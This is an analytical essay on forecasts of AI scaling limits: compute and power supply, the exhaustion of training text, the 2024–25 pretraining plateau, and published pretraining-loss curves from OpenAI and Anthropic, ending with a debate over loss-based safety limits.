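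In 2026 the supply of compute is still keeping up with fourfold growth, which would put the largest run at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by December. The largest known data center, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, it could do about four times that much computation in 100 days. But no public estimate shows that anyone has trained a model on that scale, and the 2030 run would need 13 times as many chips as Colossus 2.

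Electricity still looks like the tightest constraint. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, while the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4–16 gigawatts, according to a later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Another Epoch AI paper, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. According to that paper, the power would be harder to secure than the money or chips.

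### The compute crunch of 2026

The best argument that a limit is still coming is that training compute grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power of chips sold grows only 2.5-fold. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while if they last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Companies have more room to increase their share of chips. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But a company that started at 12.5% and doubled its share every year would be using all of it in three years.

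*Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding could not sustain the current growth in pretraining compute beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050.

Training also competes for chips with inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. Nvidia's newest chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long ones that AI agents often make. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are, and a small model needs much less compute per token. Efficiency is also improving.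 By November, Epoch AI found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

Users had already noticed a shortage of computing power. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, while OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the shortage to growing bottlenecks in memory and packaging, the two steps that Epoch AI had identified in 2024.

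Some companies have chips but can't power them. According to a Business Insider report recounted in *Explained* (Singh, 2026), Amazon expected $5 billion of Nvidia equipment in August and about $3 billion a month after that, and was storing some of it in warehouses until power was available. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists shortages of equipment and labor, as well as permit delays. Money can't quickly fix all of these problems. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that new transmission lines took about ten years and that new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

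Other warnings about electricity are exaggerated. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* claims that demand is ten times the supply, but the figures behind it, from the insurance broker Howden, are growth rates. Data centers' demand has risen 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown 2% a year. Data centers accounted for only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Developers can also generate their own power, and Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines.

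Financing is also under strain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers were counting on the same few customers, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, paid $846 million in interest in one quarter. Net debt at IREN, a smaller competitor, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion.

The shortage makes the debt somewhat less worrying, because companies should find it easier to repay what they borrowed if customers want more computing power than they can supply. The debt is most dangerous when purchased chips sit idle for lack of electricity, since the interest is due whether or not they run. So far, the overall supply of compute has kept growing despite the delays.

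### Verdicts

| Prediction | Outcome | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pesenti: experiments will not cost nine or ten figures | False from the start | Training runs cost hundreds of millions, and developers can afford a billion |
| Pesenti: costs cannot keep rising tenfold a year | Still standing | Growth fell to between two- and fourfold |
| Thompson and colleagues: compute costs will soon halt progress along current lines | Real but bypassed | Methods and chips improved, and budgets grew |
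| Lohn and Musser: the 3.4-month doubling will break | Still standing | It broke, as predicted |
| Lohn and Musser: progress will depend far less on adding compute | False from the start | Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 |
| CSET: demand for the largest models is slowing | False from the start | Developers went on to train models with 25 times GPT-4's compute |
| Epoch AI: power and chips cap training runs near 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 | Still standing | Not yet due, and chip supply is on course |
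| *Slowdown After 2028*: funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 | Still standing | Not yet due |

The 2030 forecast can be tested earlier. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI's fourfold trend passes that level around October 2026, so if nobody has trained such a model by the deadline, training will be more than half a year behind the trend. But developers often keep their compute secret, so the lack of a public estimate would not prove that nobody had done it.

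## The prediction that training text would run out

Data was the fourth constraint in Epoch AI's study of 2030. Chipmakers can build more factories if someone pays for them, but demand from AI developers won't lead people to write much more on the web. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If both trends continue, developers must eventually use all the text there is. The best-known forecast of when this will happen comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who have published two very different answers.

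### Counting the text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the size of training datasets with the stock of available text. The largest dataset then had about 2 trillion words, and datasets were growing by more than 50% a year. The stock was much harder to estimate. They combined five methods, including counting internet users and measuring Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and got a range of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words.

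Developers did not want most of that text. They preferred books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. Villalobos and colleagues added up the digitized books, papers and public code, assumed that these would form 30–50% of a good dataset, and estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token. The paper's accompanying post, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gave mid-2024 as the median date when this text would be used up, with a 90% range from mid-2023 to September 2025.

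Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave a second answer in a new version of the paper. They estimated a stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's summary, *Will we run out of data?*, attributes the change to two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web text can train models better than curated collections do, which multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five. Models can also be trained on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Multiplying 10 trillion tokens by these factors gives 100–250 trillion, so the two findings explain most of the increase.

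The 2022 forecast was right about demand for training text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, exceeding the entire estimated stock at about the predicted date. But datasets kept growing, so the stock must have been larger than estimated.

### How much text a model needs

Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or about 7% of the 300 trillion. Training compute is about 6ND, and with N = D/20 this becomes 6D²/20, so

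D = √(20C/6)

where D is the number of tokens and C is training compute. Villalobos and colleagues expected training to catch up with the stock at about 400 trillion tokens. That corresponds to a model with 20 trillion parameters and 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4.

The text requirement grows only with the square root of compute, so a fivefold annual increase in compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text each year. At that rate, doubling the stock of text delays its exhaustion by ln 2/ln 2.24 years, or about ten months.

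The developers of the most capable models keep their dataset sizes secret, but several developers of large open models publish theirs. The figures below come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active for each token | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
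|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 11% |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 8% |

All three models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which makes the 20-token rule hard to apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 21 tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, but about 670 counting only the active ones. Compute depends on the active parameters, and by that measure DeepSeek used almost six times as much text as the rule recommends for the same compute.

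Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this brings the limit closer. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would run out by 2027 if developers used five times the recommended tokens per parameter, and by 2025 if they used 100 times. No developer has reported coming close to using it all. If the requirement grew 2.2-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, it would reach 300 trillion in early 2029.

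### Using the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text about four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much fresh text. The 300 trillion token estimate already allows for such repetition.

Further passes help less, and eventually they do harm. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, loss falls with every extra pass, but Kim and colleagues saw loss start to rise after a model with 300 million parameters made too many passes over 200 million tokens. The model was overfitting, which means learning the details of its training text at the expense of patterns that also hold in new text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, but they left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted their formula.

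Kim and colleagues reduced the problem with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters during training. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one, which let the models benefit from 8 to 16 passes. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimated that with unlimited compute, the two methods together would match standard training with 5.17 times less text. At 2.2-fold growth a year, that would delay the shortage by two years. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random words in the text during part of the training. This had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much text, which would delay the shortage by about four months.

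Both results come from tiny experiments. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens in their main tests, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 165,000 times as much text. The researchers expect the savings to persist with more text, but they are extrapolating.

Developers could also keep the text fixed and make the model larger. Epoch AI estimated that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off, or almost three years at the current pace. That may be too optimistic, because the estimate relies on the Chinchilla formula, in which a shortage of text harms a large model no more than a small one. Xu and colleagues found that it harms larger models more.

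### Private text, books and images

A lot of text is not on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using both would triple the largest estimate of the stock but delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and competing companies own different parts of the text.

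Developers do buy text. DeepSeek lists licensed data alongside public web pages among its sources, and Reflection got some of its web pages from outside providers. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reports in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* that AI companies have been ordering between 1,000 and a million old books at a time. A million books of 100,000 words each would contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. Buying books on this scale makes sense as a way to get better text, but it adds very little to the total.

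Commissioned data is similar. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that Snorkel AI's revenue grew 18-fold in a year after the company switched from selling labelling tools to selling finished datasets. Experts set the standards for these datasets, and programs and AI models then produce most of the examples. Paying people to write everything would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

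Images and video are plentiful, but Villalobos and colleagues concluded that there were not enough of them to prevent a shortage. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that mixing in images early improved the model's handling of both text and images. This is encouraging, but the model already had plenty of text, and using images to make up for a lack of text would be harder.

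### Synthetic data and model collapse

AI models can write far more than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, about four times the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text. It is uncertain whether other models can learn much from this output.

In a 2024 Nature paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Within a few generations the models were producing nonsense, an outcome called model collapse.

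When models train on text written by earlier models, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular disease, and a model writes 1,000 new documents that mention it at the same rate. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents will not learn about the disease, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

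Keeping the original text in the training data prevents most of this damage, because each new model can relearn what the previous one lost. Villalobos and colleagues cite several papers, including Shumailov and colleagues' own, in which mixing human and generated text reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the original text instead of replacing it, and their models did not collapse. Developers can do much the same by keeping the web pages they collected before chatbots existed. These experiments show that generated text need not ruin a model, but not that it can replace human text.

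Developers now try to filter out careless machine-written text while adding synthetic text of their own. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek removes mass-produced pages from its web data to lower the risk of model collapse. *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe training data that includes synthetic text, and stronger models wrote some of the text used for A.X K2. A model trained on a stronger model's text is in a better position than the models Shumailov and colleagues studied, which were trained on text from models of equal strength.

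### Learning from checked answers

Synthetic data works best when a program can check it. In reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, for example, a model can learn from its correct solutions even if most of its attempts fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

This kind of reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. Reflection's main run for Beam produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* found no sign of a plateau as the compute for this stage increased. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the faster progress because, as Epoch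 AI points out, models also began using more compute to answer each question at around the same time. But neither change required much new human text.

### Does text limit training now?

Researchers who study the shortage still describe it as a future event. Xu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that pretraining was "likely to enter" a period in which data is the limit. The published datasets are consistent with this, since the largest one in the table is a ninth of the estimated stock. The leading companies may be closer to the limit, but they don't publish their figures.

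Good text on some subjects is already scarce. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones. On average, Reflection used its code 2.3 times, its science and engineering text 2.1 times and its English web text 1.5 times, but it left out part of its web text in other languages. Beam's loss still matched the prediction from smaller models. Those models had repeated their data to the same degree, so the match shows that repetition did no more harm at full scale than predicted, though it may still have done some harm.

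Better sorting can increase the supply of good text. Reflection found that standard filters would have thrown away 80–88% of its technical web text, about 1.8 trillion tokens. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from choosing text more carefully. They may have been too pessimistic, since Patel and Han later found that newer datasets had improved training efficiency more than newer model designs had.

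姚 argues that as high-quality public text runs short, adding parameters and compute no longer brings a proportional improvement. But scaling laws predict diminishing returns even with unlimited text, so diminishing returns aren't evidence of a shortage.

The 2022 limit of about 11 trillion tokens was too low even when it was published, because developers have since passed it using text that mostly existed at the time. The revised forecast, that training will use up the public stock of text between 2026 and 2032, could still prove correct. A reported dataset of more than 100 trillion tokens would be a sign that it is on track.

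Villalobos and colleagues never predicted that progress would stop when the text ran out. In 2022 they estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and in 2024 they thought developers would probably find ways around the shortage. The stronger claim, that AI can't keep improving without ever more human text, comes closest to "real but bypassed", although developers found a way around the limit before they reached it. Their evidence that this works comes mainly from mathematics and code, so a shortage of text could still slow progress in subjects where no program can check the answers.

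## The pretraining plateau of 2024 and 2025

Pretraining seemed to stall while the text shortage was still only a forecast. Within one week in November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest large training runs had disappointed the companies that paid for them.

According to The Information, OpenAI's next big model, called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported Ilya Sutskever's view that the gains from pretraining had levelled off, and Bloomberg found similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes how all three companies were shifting effort from pretraining to fine-tuning and to methods that let a model work through an answer in several steps.

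The reports relied on what employees told journalists, and no company published a loss curve, so outsiders had to judge from the products. Understanding AI pointed out that for a year the leading labs had released surprisingly strong small models, but no big models dramatically better than the old ones. Anthropic had promised both a small Claude 3.5 Haiku and a large Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, but it only ever released Haiku.

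The idea soon reached legal writers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing AI rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Input tokens cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o's, and Sam Altman warned users that the model would not beat reasoning models on benchmarks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that GPT-4.5 scaled up pretraining compute by another factor of ten and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. Ord thinks the labs boasted about their new reasoning models while playing down the end of a remarkable era of ever larger pretraining runs.

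GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took less compute than training GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had taken far more than the last. To people who already believed in the plateau, this looked like an admission by OpenAI that they were right.

### Why the large runs might have disappointed

The simplest explanation is that loss no longer fell as the scaling law predicted, or that lower loss no longer made models more capable.

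Even if the scaling law held perfectly, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would reduce loss by only about a third as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a smaller improvement doesn't show that the law failed. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 took only about ten times as much as GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.15, roughly the Chinchilla value, a 70-fold increase removes 47% of the reducible loss. A further tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining 53%, which is about 15% of the original amount.

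Developers may also have had too few chips. Before 2024, probably nobody had a training cluster of more than about 30,000 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for four months, such a cluster could do 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is six times the estimate for GPT-4 and too few to repeat the 70-fold step.

Pretraining may instead have stalled because developers stopped scaling it up. A company with limited chips will use them wherever they improve its models most, and from late 2024 that seemed to be reinforcement learning.

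These explanations imply different patterns in loss and capability. If scaling had stopped working, loss should have stayed high whatever developers did next. If developers lacked chips, loss should have started falling again once larger clusters were ready. If developers had moved their effort to reinforcement learning, capability should have kept rising while loss stayed flat.

### How reinforcement learning raises ability without lowering loss

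Researchers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning, and the measurement doesn't require the model to solve any problems. If a company builds two products from the same base model and gives one much more reinforcement learning, both have the same pretraining loss.

Reinforcement learning changes what a model does when it writes on its own. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will solve 0.9^10, or about 35%, of such problems. If training teaches the model to check its work and correct half of its mistakes, it will get each step right 95% of the time and solve about 60%. The model may still be no better at predicting the next token in somebody else's code.

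Longer answers also help, because a transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses far more computation on a problem than one that answers in 100.

Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining. If the base model never solves a problem, it gets no reward and learns nothing from that problem. Jakub Pachocki's post for OpenAI traces reasoning models back to GPT-4, which already worked through problems in writing well enough for OpenAI to see that the skill was worth training.

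Reinforcement learning may have helped most on the kinds of tasks developers trained for. Epoch AI suggests this as one reason progress did not speed up on the coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, since recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task.

The companies also changed over at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, argues that the faster growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index from mid-to-late 2024 was specifically an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. If both accelerations had the same cause, part of Anthropic's apparently new acceleration was the effect of reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

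### Ord's argument that these gains are expensive

In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. A token with a loss of 0.9 nats carries about 1.3 bits. For a model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, pretraining on the same number of tokens therefore provides at least 13,000 times as much information. Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of training with reinforcement learning than with pretraining.

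However, information about whether a proof works is more useful than information about whether the next character is a comma, and much of what a model learns in pretraining is closer to the second kind. Ord's ratio shows that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach facts, but it can still be efficient for teaching a model to use what it already knows.

Two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, show more directly how much compute is needed. They plot o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute. With about 100 times as much compute per answer, the score rises from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for compute spent on reinforcement learning is half as steep, so the same improvement would take 10,000 (100²) times as much. However, a developer pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question, but for training only once.

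Developers spent so little on reinforcement learning in 2024 that it seemed cheap. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that by Grok 4, and possibly GPT-5, developers were using almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The commenter argued that if the boost from this increase ended there, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. That forecast was reasonable if pretraining stayed flat.

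### What the loss figures show

Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published their companies' loss figures in November and December 2026, so people could then check the claimed plateau against data. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives the values in the table.

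| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

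The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so their losses are not comparable. Their capability scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones.

Small differences in loss add up over a passage of text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o would assign a typical 100-token stretch of code about 1.8 times the probability that GPT-4 does. The factor is 30 for GPT-4.5 and about 3 million for GPT-6.2 Astra.

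OpenAI's pretraining stalled. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, except in GPT-4.5, and thezvi puts even GPT-5.2 at about GPT-4's level. Capability rose quickly over the same period. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher.

By this measure, GPT-4.5 was better than its reputation. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, which came out nine months earlier. Before the acceleration of 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year. If the two scales are similar, GPT-4.5 was ahead of that trend. It looked weak because o1 had come out first, cost much less to use and scored higher.

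It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law, because only OpenAI knows which curve it had fitted to its own smaller models. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower. OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.732 with an unreleased model, so the floor on this text must be lower than that, and GPT-4's reducible loss must have been at least 0.178. With the Chinchilla exponent, ten times the compute should have lowered the loss by at least 0.052, even without two years of better methods, so GPT-4.5 was a disappointment by that standard. But with the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 paper and a floor of about 0.6, the law predicts a drop of 0.034, which matches the result.

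Anthropic's figures are evidence against a wall that affected every lab. Claude 3 Opus, its largest model in early 2024, had a loss of 0.295. Four months later, the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279. Anthropic had made a smaller, better base model, which fits the pattern that Understanding AI noticed in the products. Loss then stayed the same through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, presumably because Anthropic kept using the same base model or a very similar one.

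More chips don't seem to be the main reason for Anthropic's later progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who also worked on the 2020 scaling paper, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that were the best available. That is at most five times the estimate for GPT-4 and at most a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Better methods and data probably account for much of the fall in loss. Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, though it would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This bears out Caputo's worry about the law, because 10^26 FLOP is the threshold in California's and New York's rules for frontier models.

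The stall that journalists described in 2024 was therefore real, but AI developers found a way around it. Some people drew the stronger conclusion that further pretraining would bring little improvement, which was false from the start. OpenAI's loss fell below 0.8 in 2026, which would have been impossible if the loss had a floor anywhere near 0.9.

### The sudden fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times.

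The new rate is more informative than its ratio to the old rate, because the old rate was so close to zero that small changes in it change the ratio a lot. Most of the fall before 2026 happened in one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 has a slope of about 0.017 a year, which would make the sharp fall in 2026 a ninefold acceleration. A line from GPT-4 to o3, released two months after GPT-4.5, has a slope of only 0.004, which would make the acceleration about fortyfold.

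Some of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that makes longer tokens raises the loss of an equally good model. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.877 with the old one, a clear improvement on GPT-4. The plateau may therefore have been less flat than it looks in the published figures. But the change can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

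The test set is also small, and Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. thezvi doubts it. Every model predicted the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would have shifted all the losses together without bending the curve. A bias that favors recent models would be a bigger problem. If AI wrote part of that code, for example, newer models might predict it more easily because they trained on similar code.

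Anthropic's curve is a useful check because it comes from another company and different text. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, or 2.4 times as fast. This slightly overstates the speedup, because the last point is an unreleased model and the earlier ones are dated by release. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic, but a less clear one. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

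That difference supports the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the METR analysis. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then released its backlog of improvements all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for one or more larger runs, which usually take three to four months each. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be more convincing.

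OpenAI gives a similar explanation. A footnote to Pachocki's post attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

The next few models should help to show whether 2026 was mainly a year of catching up. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. If 2026 was mainly catch-up, loss should return to roughly that pace, and OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 around September 2027. At the pace of 2026, it would get there by about February 2027. The date matters because Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

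### When loss and capability part ways

A forecaster who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024 and then expected a large jump in 2026, which general measures of capability don't show. METR found no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or in its own similar index, that matches the break in loss.

The table gives a rough idea of the mismatch. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in 11 months while their loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained about 27 points in 19 months while their loss fell by 0.141. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o as loss fell by 0.028. If pretraining had continued to add points at that rate per unit of loss, it alone should have added about 50 points in the second period.

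Three METR researchers suggested a possible reason in a research note on December 5, as Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how efficiently they use extra output tokens, and improving that efficiency can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. METR's hypothesis is that OpenAI's models got better at using long answers during the plateau and better at prediction afterwards, and that the two trends happened to combine into a fairly steady line. This would also explain why the comment about Grok 4 was too pessimistic, since pretraining picked up again just as further growth in reinforcement learning was becoming harder.

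A one-point gain on an index may also matter more at some levels than at others. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. An average over many benchmarks could easily miss such a change. But models were also improving in other ways at the time, and thezvi points out that the timing alone doesn't show that lower loss caused the breakthroughs.

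### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

Part of Pachocki's case also applies to forecasting. Loss is a single number that has stayed useful from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026, while the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by GPT-4. Developers also know the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a product. Someone with access to that number could see a stronger model coming months before the public does.

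Its first weakness is that nobody knows the floor. The table shows how much effective compute the drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have required at different possible floors, assuming an exponent of 0.15.

| Floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4o | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 3-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.504 | 0.361 | 9-fold |
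| 0.6 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 70-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 3,100-fold |

The same fall in loss could be a modest advance or an enormous one. The floor also makes a future slowdown hard to interpret, because a flattening loss curve could mean that progress has stopped or that the model has almost nothing left to learn from that text.

Comparing base models from different companies is difficult but possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because both companies use the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. Companies would still need test text that none of them had trained on, and a company whose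 training data resembled that text would have an advantage.

Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, but a strong model can also have high loss.

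He also thinks a limit would be easy to game. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, add a second training objective, or test the model on text with unfamiliar formatting. Each of these could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, whereas to get a worse capability score it would have to sell a worse model or lie about the score. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published so far are less suspect because no limit existed when they measured them.

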